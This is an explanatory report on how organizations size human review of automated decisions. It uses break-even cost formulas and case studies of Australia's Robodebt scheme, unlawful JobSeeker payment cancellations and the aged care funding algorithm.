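# When organizations restored human review after automated decisions failed, and whether it lasted

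## How review bands work and what counts as a reversal

Government agencies and companies use computer systems to make decisions about people, such as whether to pay a benefit, approve a loan, demand repayment of a debt or take down a video. The system usually settles most cases itself and sends the rest, called the review band, to an employee. A wider band costs more and slows decisions, while a narrower one lets more of the system's mistakes through, so organizations keep adjusting it. Several have cut the band, caused serious harm, and then put people back. Australia did so with Robodebt, a scheme that raised welfare debts with very little human checking. Similar episodes occurred in the Dutch childcare benefits system, in US pandemic lending (where officials approved some disaster loans in batches), at Michigan's unemployment agency, and at companies such as YouTube, Klarna and Amazon.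 The harm is usually well documented, but it is harder to find out whether the returning employees corrected the errors, how much employing them cost, and whether they were still there a few years later.

### How a system sorts cases

In the simplest arrangement, the system gives each case a score between 0 and 1, such as the estimated probability that a loan application is fraudulent. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe the common set-up with two thresholds. The system approves applications that score below the lower threshold and refuses those above the upper one, and a person reviews those in between. In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 applications a month and sets its thresholds at 0.04 and 0.96. If 1,500 applications score in between, its review band is 15% of the caseload.

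C. K. Chow published a rule for setting such thresholds in 1970, which *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates for decisions with two possible outcomes. If handing over a case is a fifth as bad as making a mistake, the system should decide alone only when it is more than 80% sure, so the review band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. Past either threshold, the exact score makes no difference, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same automatic decision.

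Organizations often set the review budget first and derive the thresholds from it. In Muric and Minton's version, an organization fixes the number of cases its staff can review, then picks the thresholds that yield the most correct decisions within that number. If all mistakes count equally, staff should see the cases scored nearest 0.5, where the automatic answer is most likely to be wrong. Each added reviewer then gets slightly less doubtful cases than the last, so the returns diminish. Trimming a band can look harmless partly because the first cases to drop out are those in which reviewers seldom found anything, and a manager who cuts a little at a time may see no damage for quite a while.

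Many agencies use rules instead of scores, such as "send a caseworker every claim above a set amount" or "send every claim where two databases disagree". These rules also create a review band, and organizations commonly narrow a band in one of three ways. An organization can move a threshold, say from 0.96 to 0.90, so that the system refuses more applications without human review. It can rewrite a rule so that a mismatch between databases triggers a letter instead of a phone call from a caseworker. Or it can cut staff, which is the hardest narrowing to spot from outside because the thresholds and rules stay the same. If ten reviewers spend an hour on each of 1,500 cases a month, five reviewers can spend half an hour on each case or an hour on half of them.

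### Wrongful action and wrongful payment

A wrongful action is an error against the person concerned, such as a false debt, a wrongly refused benefit or the removal of a video that broke no rule. Systems that pay out or reclaim money can also make wrongful payments, which are errors in the applicant's favour, such as a loan paid to a fraudster.

Different people bear these errors, as a US Supreme Court case about entirely human decisions shows. A state agency concluded from medical reports that a disabled worker named Eldridge had recovered, and his Social Security payments stopped. Writing for the majority in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Powell (1976) held that Eldridge had no right to a hearing before the payments ended. Powell weighed the individual's interest, the risk of error and the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.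 When the agency wrongly ends a benefit, the recipient goes without that income during the appeal, which then took more than a year, and gets the arrears only if he wins. When the agency keeps paying someone ineligible, the public loses the money, and Powell doubted that the government would recover much of it. He added that because welfare budgets are limited, protecting undeserving recipients may leave less money for deserving ones.

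Justice Brennan dissented, noting that Eldridge's family had lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession, and that parents and children were sleeping in one bed. Back payments do not undo such losses, so an agency that counts only unpaid benefits will underestimate the harm of a wrongful action.

Companies face a similar split. A company loses money directly when it pays a fraudster, whereas wrongly closing an account or deleting a video hurts the customer first, and hurts the company only if the customer complains, leaves or sues. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, argued that a firm that causes accidents weighs the harm multiplied by the probability that it will have to pay. If that probability is below one, the firm buys less safety equipment than would be best for society, and the shortfall grows as the probability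 falls. Posner had factories and similar businesses in mind, and the argument needs some care when applied to a welfare agency, which answers to ministers, auditors and newspapers more than to damages claims. But in both settings, the organization bases its decisions on the losses that reach it.

### When review pays for itself

Posner's article also includes an early version of the calculation used to set the width of a review band. He proposed that legal procedure should minimize the sum of error costs and the direct cost of running the process, and he treated the expected cost of error as the probability of an error times the loss if it happens. To decide whether someone facing deportation or the loss of a licence should get a full hearing, one compares the error costs the hearing would avoid with the cost of holding it.

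Applied to a single case in an automated system, the comparison gives a break-even rule. Review the case when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the automatic result is wrong, q is the chance that a reviewer corrects it if it is wrong, L is the loss from the error, and c is the cost of one review.

Suppose a review costs 40 and a wrongful action does 8,000 worth of harm, but the organization has to answer for only one such harm in eight. It then counts an average loss of 1,000 per wrongful action. If reviewers catch every error, review is worth its cost when p, the probability that an action is wrongful, exceeds 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4%. After a scandal, when courts and journalists take up every case, the organization counts the full 8,000 and the threshold falls to 0.5%. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the threshold rises to 1%.

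| Invented situation (c = 40 throughout) | Counted loss L | Share of errors corrected q | Review starts at p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 1,000 | 1 | 4% |
| Just after it | 8,000 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Just after it, with weaker reviewers | 8,000 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Some years on, attention fading | 2,000 | 0.5 | 4% |
| Counted loss back where it began | 1,000 | 0.5 | 8% |

The last two rows show how a band can narrow again without anyone deciding that review was a mistake. Attention moves elsewhere, the counted loss falls, and the organization lets the extra staff go based on the same calculation it used to justify them. It can even end up with less review than before the scandal (4% against 8%), because it has since learned that its reviewers miss half of what they look for.

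The cost of review has the same effect. If the agency with 10,000 applications and 1,500 in the band starts review at 0.5%, and that brings in 6,000 applications, its monthly cost rises from 60,000 to 240,000. Solving the rule for c gives the highest price worth paying for a review. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives a break-even price of this kind for systems that pass ambiguous cases to human experts. Whether review has become too expensive depends on p, q and L as well as wages, so it is fair to ask a manager who says it has for those figures.

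The two kinds of error need separate values of L. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. Its main scenario assigns a loss of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert's review. If the expert is always right, they should check a "safe" prediction whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, but a "too warm" prediction only when that chance exceeds 33%. An agency with similar weights, counting a wrongful payment at 100 and a wrongful refusal at 3, would check nearly all its approvals and send out most refusals unreviewed, so even a wide review band might do little for the people refused.

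The simple rule ignores the possibility that a tired or badly informed reviewer will overturn a correct result. In the third row of the table, review starts at 1%. If the reviewer also spoils one correct result in every hundred, at the same loss of 8,000, the starting point rises to about 2.9%. Yu and colleagues include such errors in their calculation and prove that review raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the cases the reviewer receives. In their river data the break-even was about 93% accuracy, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the decisions worse.

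Organizations can't observe p directly. They have to estimate it from past cases, and a lower threshold requires a finer estimate. Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model of error risk to 1,195 past days, about 8% of them wrongly predicted. It ranked errors slightly better than the original model's own confidence did. But using it to choose cases for review sent 44% of days to the expert, against 31% under Chow's rule, and cost more overall (0.567 a day against 0.416, where a review costs 1). The costs are illustrative and the setting is a river, so the exact figures will not carry over to welfare or lending, but the difficulty of estimating p probably will. An agency that sets a 0.5% threshold after a scandal is unlikely to know enough about rare errors to apply it.

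Unfamiliar cases make it worse. When Yu and colleagues moved their system to ten other river stations, a built-in check flagged every case as unlike the training data and sent them all to the expert. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only assuming an unlimited supply of reviewers who make no mistakes. An emergency program with many new applicants is in much the same position, but has a limited number of reviewers.

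### Review in name only

Review is nominal when a person is present in the process but lacks the time, information or authority to change the result. In the break-even rule, this means that q, the share of errors reviewers correct, is close to zero. If reviewers correct one error in fifty, then even with a counted loss of 8,000, review is worth its cost only for cases that are more than 25% likely to be wrong.

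The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has tried to define the difference, because British law attaches special safeguards to significant decisions made without "meaningful" human involvement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance on automated decision-making, published for consultation in March 2026. It describes a reviewer who looks at the decision before it takes effect, has the discretion and authority to change it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes the relevant data into account. These conditions apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks, which leave some cases unreviewed, do not satisfy them. Human involvement in designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any individual case.

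The ICO found that human review easily goes wrong in recruitment. Most of the employers it dealt with believed that they used scoring tools only to support human decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees each candidate's answers and a red, amber or green rating. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but reads the green files and rejects the red ones after a glance. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button, while it considers that the successful candidates in the same competition had a proper human decision.

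This should lower our confidence in what organizations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government study of businesses using AI in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. Those businesses may well believe what they reported, as the recruiters presumably did.

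### Reversals, fading and how to measure them

Widening a band means changing rules, thresholds or staffing so that people review more cases, or review each one more fully. A reversal is a widening that an organization makes in response to harm that followed an earlier narrowing. If an agency hires more reviewers because its budget grew, it has widened its band, but that isn't a reversal. Fading is a narrowing that comes after a reversal and is made by the same organization or under the same rules.

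Comparing an organization's practice before it cut human review, after the harm and some years later helps distinguish a real reversal from one that was only announced. The comparison should include the share of cases that a person reviews, and the time and information the reviewer has for each case. The share can mislead on its own, because an agency that raises it from 5% to 50% with the same staff has cut the average time per case to a tenth. Information matters because a reviewer who sees only the system's conclusion can do little except agree with it.

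The third is the power to override, meaning to replace the system's result with one's own. The override rate is an unreliable measure of this power. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the parties drew on the same appeals system to argue for error rates from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only some of the appealed ones, and Justice Powell declined to treat the statistics as decisive. A low override rate may also mean either that the system works well or that reviewers are afraid to overrule it. Written rules about who may change a result, and evidence that reviewers have used them to overrule the system, are a better guide.

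The fourth is whether the change rests on a statute, an internal policy, or a temporary budget for extra staff. A statute will probably last longest, since temporary staff leave when the money runs out and a policy can be rewritten, but legislatures can change statutes too. Britain used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects except under specific conditions. The ICO explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that rule with one that permits such decisions more widely, provided that organizations put safeguards in place.

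Not every episode runs from a narrower review band to harm to a wider band. The Paycheck Protection Program, the US pandemic loan scheme that Congress created in 2020, had no earlier practice of its own to return to. Harm can also come from a bad rule that employees would have had to apply just as the computer did. Adding reviewers then changes nothing until somebody changes the rule or lets reviewers question it. An organization can also widen its band for one kind of error while narrowing it for the other, so the same year looks like a reversal to a taxpayer and the opposite to a claimant.

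## Robodebt: human checks removed and restored, 2015 to 2020

Under Robodebt, the Australian government took staff out of most of the work of establishing welfare debts and treated a crude estimate of a person's income as proof that they owed money. It restored some staff within months of the first complaints but kept treating the estimates as proof until November 2019, so people went on receiving false debts for almost three more years.

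### How staff checked a debt before 2015

The Department of Human Services paid welfare benefits through an office called Centrelink. Benefits depended on recipients' earnings each fortnight, which they reported themselves. To catch under-reporting, the department compared these reports with the income employers had declared to the tax office. Glenn (2017) described the procedure in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* while he was acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies.

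The comparison turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk and gave about 20,000 of the riskiest to compliance officers, because it could not afford to investigate the rest. An officer sent the recipient a legal notice asking for payslips. If the payslips did not arrive, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then entered the earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator. The officer also decided whether to add a 10% recovery fee, which did not apply to anyone with a reasonable excuse for failing to declare income.

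Officers could also find mistakes in the data. A search of the business register might show that someone had declared their wages under a different name for the employer ("Maccas" for McDonald's, in Glenn's example), and a phone call might show that the employer had given the tax office the wrong dates. Between 2007 and 2010, about 17% to 25% of discrepancies led to no further action after the department contacted the person.

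The other 280,000 or so discrepancies each year led to no debt. Some must have involved real overpayments, so the arrangement cost the public money. The amount is uncertain, because the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt thought, in a passage reposted by Self-Employed Australia, that the 20,000 files reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the overpayments. But recipients kept the money when nobody had looked at their case, a default that Robodebt reversed.

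### Narrowing in two steps

In early 2015 the department proposed to pursue every discrepancy back to 2010–11. The government included the proposal in a budget package that it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this measure (all sums are in Australian dollars).

In the first step, from July 2015, officers still worked through 100,000 cases by hand, but they no longer sent legal notices or contacted employers for evidence. If a recipient did not reply in full, the officer spread the person's annual income evenly over the period and calculated a debt from that. For people who never replied, the review was nominal because the officer had nothing to check the estimate against. People who did reply at least spoke to someone who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures.

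The second step removed most of the officers. The online system started with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and went into full use that September. It sent recipients a letter giving them 21 days to confirm or correct the tax office's figures online, then a reminder. If they still did not respond, it estimated their income, calculated the debt, added the 10% fee and issued the bill. Officers saw a case only if the system could not accept the information the recipient had entered, or if the recipient disputed the result.

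| Period | Cases | Who had to find the pay records | Who calculated the debt | Use of averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2015 | About 20,000 a year | Officer, from the recipient and then the employer | Officer | Last resort |
| July 2015 to June 2016 | 100,000 | Recipient | Officer | Default |
| July 2016 to January 2017 | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 | Recipient | System, with officers handling exceptions | Default |
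| From February 2017 | Same plan | Recipient, now with bank statements accepted | System, with officers handling more exceptions | Default |

The planned caseload was about 39 times the old one. The Senate inquiry's *Introduction and background*, published by the Parliament of Australia, puts the number of people affected between November 2016 and March 2017 at 200,000 or more. The department was then sending about 20,000 letters a week, opening as many cases in a week as its officers used to investigate in a year.

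The department had shifted the work of gathering evidence to recipients, who were badly placed to do it. The tax office asks people with simple tax affairs to keep their records for only two years, but the department was asking about income from as far back as 2010. Some employers had closed, and former employees have no legal power to demand payroll records from the others.

### Income averaging

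The scheme relied on an estimate called income averaging. The system divided the income an employer had reported to the tax office equally among the fortnights in which the employer said the person had worked, and treated the result as the person's earnings for each fortnight. This works well enough for someone on a steady wage, but it can produce a debt the person doesn't owe if their income was uneven or their employer gave the wrong dates.

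This example is invented and uses a simplified income test. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13. The benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She earns nothing while she is claiming, so she correctly receives $500 each fortnight, or $6,500 in all.

Her former employer has told the tax office that she earned $26,000 and, by mistake, that she worked there all year. The system divides $26,000 by 26 and assumes that she earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had no job. On that income her benefit would have been

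500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50

so the system concludes that the department overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850. The 10% fee brings the bill to $6,435, nearly everything she received.

One person who complained to Glenn's office, whom he calls Ms H, had almost exactly this experience. She left a job in November 2010, moved, and claimed unemployment benefit, telling Centrelink that she had stopped work. The tax office's data showed her in that job for the whole financial year. In 2016 she did not respond to the first letter, and the system billed her $5,874.53.

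She then asked for a reassessment and uploaded bank statements and her employment contract. A compliance officer reviewed the case and wrongly decided that she had worked all year. Debt collectors demanded payment. Staff told her that she needed payslips and a separation certificate and that contacting the employer was her responsibility, though the business had changed hands several times. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

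Averaging could produce a wrong debt even when the dates were right. Mr S, a casual security guard, said that he had claimed benefits only in periods when he had no shifts. He confirmed the tax office's annual figure online because it was correct, and got a bill for $3,777.43, which the department later cut to zero. Averaging can also work in a recipient's favour. When Glenn asked how many debts were likely to be too high and how many too low, the department said that it had not modelled this.

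The department had long known that averaging income over 12 months gives the wrong answer for someone who worked only part of the year. Its guidelines warned of this and allowed officers to use averaging only after they had tried every possible way to find the actual income.

### The 2017 changes and why the harm continued

Complaints rose sharply at the end of 2016. Glenn's office met the department three times in January 2017, and the department began to change the system. From 20 January its letters included the compliance team's phone number, which earlier letters had left out. In February it extended the time to respond to 28 days from receipt, began using registered post, and promised to phone people who had not replied. It also accepted bank statements in place of payslips and stopped adding the 10% fee automatically for people who responded and gave a reason.

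It also widened the range of cases that officers reviewed. An officer now took over if the recipient disputed any part of the assessment, had certain kinds of income such as compensation payments, or could not find payslips or bank statements. This was a reversal, and there is some evidence that this kind of review corrected errors. In six of the complaints that Glenn described, including those of Ms H and Mr S, reassessment cut the debts from a combined $20,597 to $1,717. People who complain to an ombudsman are not a random sample, but the size of the reductions suggests that an officer with real earnings figures could remove most of a false debt.

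The recipient had to start the process, so anyone who did not respond still got an averaged debt, as did anyone who accepted the annual figure without realizing how the system would use it. In the department's 2015 pilot, only 40% of people made contact after the first letter, and half of those chose to use the tax office's data, so about 20 people in 100 would have offered different information. The clearer letters of 2017 probably raised that share, but a system that depends on replies will always miss people who have moved house, are ill or are afraid to open the envelope. On the day Glenn's report came out, Senator Rachel Siewert objected in the Australian Greens' *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system* (2017) that the department was still averaging the income of people whose earnings fluctuated.

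Sending cases to officers when people had not replied would not have helped much either. Without payroll records, an officer following the same rule would have averaged the person's income and calculated the same false debt, as officers had done by hand in 2015–16.

Glenn's investigation largely took the rule as given and concentrated on letters, help lines and usability. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. He was also reassured that about 20% of the people contacted turned out to owe nothing, much the same as under the manual process. That similarity should have been a warning. Officers had been able to clear people who never replied by getting records from their employers, but the online system raised debts against people who didn't reply, so its 20% could include only those who had answered. The online system was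 also handling lower-risk cases, and Glenn himself thought more of these might prove not to be debts.

He made eight recommendations, including that the department use its legal powers to get records when a recipient could not. The department accepted them all. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" in carrying them out, but the government kept the rule that was producing the false debts for another seven months.

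A Senate committee, in the Parliament of Australia's *Conclusions and recommendations*, asked the government to suspend the program until it had fixed every flaw in procedural fairness. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) wrote that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard appeals against federal decisions, had rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. The government neither changed its practice nor appealed to a court, whose ruling would have settled the question. Losing in court would have put all the debts at risk, whereas each tribunal loss affected only one. Whether or not anyone reasoned that way, the department's own losses were small compared with the harm, much as in Posner's argument about firms and accidents.

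In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would not change. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, thought that if the lack of a legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it certainly was by 2017.

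### November 2019 and the Amato case

In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone. Gordon Legal, a law firm, began a class action on 19 November. On 27 November, in the test case *Amato v Commonwealth*, the government consented to Federal Court declarations that a debt based on averaged tax office data was invalid.

Murphy stated the principle more fully in the 2021 declarations. Where a benefit depends on fortnightly income, a debt is not valid if it is based only on averaged tax data and the department has no evidence that the person earned a steady wage. Officials may still ask questions about a mismatch, but they need more evidence before they can claim the money. That roughly restores the position before 2015, when an officer had to look for the real figures first.

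The government ended Robodebt instead of keeping it running with more people checking its results. Beach dates the end to November 2019, while the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts it in 2020. The scheme's only expansion of human review came in February 2017, and Robodebt ended before anyone could learn whether that change would last.

### Refunds and settlements

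In 2020 the government decided to reduce to zero every debt it had raised wholly or partly through averaging, according to the *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024) by APRA, the financial regulator. In June that year the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. As social services minister in 2015, he had agreed to the development of the Robodebt proposal.

| Item | Amount | People |
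|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed | At least $1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money collected on those debts | About $751 million | About 381,000 |
| Refunded by the time of the first settlement | $707.9 million | |
| First settlement, approved June 2021 | $112 million, including legal costs | About 394,000 eligible |
| Second settlement, approved June 2026 | Up to $548.5 million | |

These figures come from Murphy and Beach. Official statements sometimes use larger numbers of people, and the class action had about 648,000 members. That total includes people who received a Robodebt letter but whose debts the department calculated from payslips or bank statements. Most of these people got nothing from the first settlement.

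The first settlement mainly compensated people for the time they had been without their money, and averaged less than $300 per person. Murphy thought this was a very favourable result for them. He saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation.

The Royal Commission then made public many thousands of documents, including a large number that the class action's lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal against the first settlement. They wanted to argue misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The parties reached a new agreement after mediation in July 2025, so no court has ruled on that claim. Beach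 approved the agreement on 23 June 2026.

Of the $548.5 million, up to $475 million is compensation, up to $60 million pays for running the claims process and $13.5 million covers legal costs. Most eligible people can take a fixed payment of $1,750 if the government collected money from them, or $1,000 if it did not but they can show that the debt caused them loss. Or they can submit evidence for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The administrators expect to finish the fixed payments by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

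The two settlements come to as much as $660.5 million, on top of the refunds of the money collected. The government had saved officers' time, but it also had to pay for what Murphy called a huge program to identify the debts and refund them.

Refunds do not make up for all of the harm. People who objected to the first settlement told Murphy of financial hardship, shame at being branded welfare cheats, and suicidal thoughts. One mother said that her son had killed himself after a demand for money she says he did not owe. Beach referred to many documented deaths connected with the debts. Unlike the first settlement, the second lets people who were close to someone who died claim for their own psychiatric illness.

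### What the Royal Commission concluded about automation

The government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, who reported on 7 July 2023. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes her main conclusion about automation, that the automation used at the outset, "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that she also found the system extremely rigid, because coded rules stayed in force until a person changed them.

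"A key factor" seems right, but it is not the whole explanation. The unlawful averaging began in July 2015, a year before the online system, when officers still did the calculations. Automation let the department apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people, most of whom the old process would never have flagged. It also removed the person most likely to notice that a particular debt made no sense.

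The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains 57 recommendations, two of them specifically about automated decisions. The first is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. Under the same recommendation, people affected should have a clear way to seek review. Departments should explain on their websites in plain language that they use automated decisions and how these work, and should make the business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The second is that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including for fairness and ease of use. The Australian Government accepted 56 of the recommendations, at least in principle, in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

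None of the 57 recommendations requires an officer to check a debt before the department raises it. The closest would have staff consider each person's circumstances before starting to collect a debt, and normally hold off while it is in dispute. Robodebt's recipients could already seek review after a debt was raised, and Ms H did so for weeks while debt collectors pursued her. Letting outside experts examine the rules might have done more, because a welfare lawyer who saw that the system divided annual income by the number of fortnights could have pointed out that the law required the actual income for each one.

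## Australian welfare, aged care and disability decisions since Robodebt

After ending Robodebt, the Australian government kept using computers to decide who gets benefits and care, and two of those systems have since caused serious trouble. Between April 2022 and July 2024, software cancelled the payments of 964 job seekers without the human decision that the law had begun to require. The agency that had run Robodebt shared responsibility for the cancellations with the employment department. In November 2025 the health department, which had no such history, took away assessors' power to change an algorithm's decisions about home care for older people. Its decision is therefore a test of whether the lesson of Robodebt spread beyond the welfare agency.

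### How job seekers lost their payments

In 2025 JobSeeker, the main unemployment benefit, ranged from $715.10 to $836.50 a fortnight outside a few exceptional cases, while a single adult needed about $978 to stay above the poverty line. Recipients must usually apply for jobs and attend appointments, and since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has governed the penalties for those who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy. Services Australia, which ran Robodebt when it was called the Department of Human Services, pays or cancels the benefit.

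A job seeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit point. After three points, the contractor managing the case checks whether the tasks are within the person's abilities, and after five, Services Australia checks again. If both consider the person capable, they enter the "Penalty Zone", where the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two weeks' payment. After the third, the payment stops and the person must wait four weeks before reapplying, losing at least $1,430 in JobSeeker payments.

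A Services Australia officer decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for each third failure. If not, the officer recorded the failure and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. This was lawful until April 2022 because the law said the government "must" reduce or cancel the payment in those circumstances. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". An officer who found no reasonable excuse now also had to consider whether cancellation was the right response, for instance if the person had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

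Neither the software nor the officers' procedures changed. Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that officers did not consider whether to impose the penalty, and that the system would not have let them decide against it. A person had therefore reviewed the excuse of each of the 964 people, but not the penalty. Nick Espie, who heads a national Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander legal service, noted in a joint statement by welfare groups that 46% of the 964 were Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people.

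Parliament passed the new law four months before the Robodebt Royal Commission was set up, although AAP, the news agency, described it as a response to the commission. The law's more modest purpose helps explain why officials overlooked it.

### Why the checks missed it

The employment department thought the amendment only brought the law into line with what officials already did. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the software cancelled payments, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the wording. Nobody considered the legal question of how a discretion would work alongside automatic cancellation.

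Services Australia came close to catching the problem. In April 2021, ten months after the prime minister's apology for Robodebt, its staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. Services Australia and the employment department met on 27 April. In a follow-up email, the department repeated that the bill would not change any processes, and Anderson found no sign that Services Australia pursued the matter. The government introduced the bill a month later.

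Both agencies also had quality checks. The employment department tested its software against its own business rules. The software followed them correctly, but the rules no longer matched the law. Services Australia's checkers were supposed to look for decisions that legislation did not support, but they also assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Another team investigated cases in which a customer had come to serious harm. It looked for signs of poor administration, which an officer who followed the procedure would not have left.

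Checking more cancellations would therefore have made no difference, because every one was correct by the standard the checkers were using. Someone needed to compare the procedure with the statute, but that was nobody's regular job. Cost does not explain the omission either. The 964 cancellations averaged about 36 a month nationwide, so two full-time officers could have spent a working day on each.

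Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, two months after the Royal Commission reported, while advising the employment department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. It received a draft in March 2024, and its secretary paused the cancellations on 4 July. Anderson thought it was unclear whether the department should have stopped in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. By March it knew enough to act, and in his view it chose "to pass the risk of the consequences for cancellation decisions to job seekers". Even after the pause, the system cancelled another 45 people's payments under a different section of the law. The secretary paused cancellations under that section in September 2024.

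As a safeguard against this kind of failure, the 2022 law required the department's secretary to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility in employment services. The department drafted one but postponed it after the Royal Commission so that it would be consistent with general rules on automation that the Attorney-General's Department was preparing. Anderson said the secretary could have issued the framework and revised it later.

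The problems went beyond this one provision. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the computer system in 2025, found it increasingly unstable and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports five software errors going back to 2018. One, which the department's IT staff found in April 2020, had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long.

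### Which penalties have resumed

Like the end of Robodebt, the pause stopped the harm without adding any reviewers. What the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations does as it restarts is more telling. *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026), by the department's secretary, set out a plan to restart in stages. The department has since confirmed that two powers returned on 26 October 2026.

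| Power | Trigger | Use before the pause | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation for persistent failures | Third failure in the Penalty Zone without a reasonable excuse | 964 people in 27 months | Paused until about early 2027 |
| Cancellation for not reconnecting | No contact or valid reason within four weeks of notice, after a suspension | More than 80,000 in one year, according to welfare groups | Resumed |
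| Suspension for refusing work | Turning down a suitable job or failing to start it | | Resumed |

For the powers that are still paused, Duggan said the government would involve people in key parts of the process, with discretion "where required by law". For the two that have resumed, he described software changes, better guidance for decision-makers and extra safeguards. The guidance implies that an official has some part in these decisions, but gives little indication of what the official can do.

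Welfare groups believe that people play a very small part in these decisions. The Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return*, claimed that the resumed rules allow officials to cancel a payment "without human oversight". The figure of 80,000 comes from a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (Antipoverty Centre, 2026). Both claims come from opponents of the whole scheme. If they are right, the department has begun with a power that it used well over 100 times as often as the one behind the 964 cancellations, and has given it less human review.

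The same statement quotes an estimate by Economic Justice Australia, a network of legal centres, that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. That figure must include cancellations under other provisions, and it is the group's own analysis, whereas Anderson's finding rests on the agencies' admission about one section of the law. The groups also say that callers to the national helpline routinely wait more than three hours. Those waits matter if the safeguard against a wrong cancellation is that people can ring within four weeks and give a reason.

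Services Australia automated this step in 2018, while Robodebt was still running, so the 964 cancellations are not quite an example of restored human review fading. The agency seems to have applied the lesson of Robodebt, that averaged income cannot prove a debt, only in the part that dealt with debts. The October 2026 restart could prove closer to an example of fading, depending on whether an official really considers each case before a payment ends and whether the promised officers are in place when the other powers return in 2027.

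Putting things right has also been slow. According to Shepparton News, many of those affected had to produce detailed historical documents to get their money back, much as Centrelink had demanded payslips from Robodebt's recipients. Anderson issued a second report in December 2025, and The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) describes failings in how the government had handled compensation. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations that concerned it. In October 2026, more than four years after the first unlawful cancellations, the department began using its own data to invite people to claim. By then it had finished consulting on a draft Digital Protections Framework but had not yet issued the framework.

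### The aged care algorithm

The health department began by deliberately removing human discretion. An assessor first interviews older Australians who want government help at home. Since November 2025, when a program called Support at Home began under a new Aged Care Act, the assessor has had to enter the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which covers physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs. The tool combines 11 separately validated questionnaires, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An algorithm then assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, worth $10,731 to $78,106 a year, and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority category.

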